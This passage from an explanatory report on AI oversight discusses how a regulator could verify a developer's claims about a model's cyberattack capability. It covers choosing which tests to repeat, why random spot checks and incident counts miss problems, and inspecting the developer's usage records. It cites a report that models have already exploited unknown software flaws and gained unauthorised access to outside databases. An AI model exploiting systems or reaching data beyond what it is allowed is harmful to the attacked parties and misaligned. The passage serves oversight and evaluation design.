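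Random checks would not be enough to catch designees' flawed tests. If the designees ran 20 tests and one was badly flawed, an overseer that repeated two at random would have only a 10% chance of choosing the flawed one. The overseer should repeat the tests on which the claim most depends, and require a new finding if the developer later gives the model better tools or more time to work. The expectation that relying on designees would cause harm is based on an analogy with aviation. Nobody has yet tried formal designees at an AI developer and measured the results.

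**Later incidents.** After the model is released, the overseer could look for attacks it helped carry out. *Trust but Verify* reports that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. One well-documented case could disprove the developer's claim, but only after someone had been attacked.

A lack of reported cases would prove little, because attackers don't announce which model they used and victims may never find out. If a country has about 1,000 serious attacks a year, that number could easily vary by 30 or more by chance, so 20 extra attacks due to the new model would not stand out. The developer's own records of how customers use the model would be more informative, and the overseer should have the right to inspect them. Those records would not help if the developer had published the model for anyone to download, because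 the developer could not see how people used their copies.

An overseer with few staff could let the developer's engineers run the broad set of tests and run the simulated attacks itself. It should bring in a second team when its own results are close to the threshold or disagree with the developer's. It should use incident reports to decide when to test again, but decide whether the original claim was true without waiting for them.
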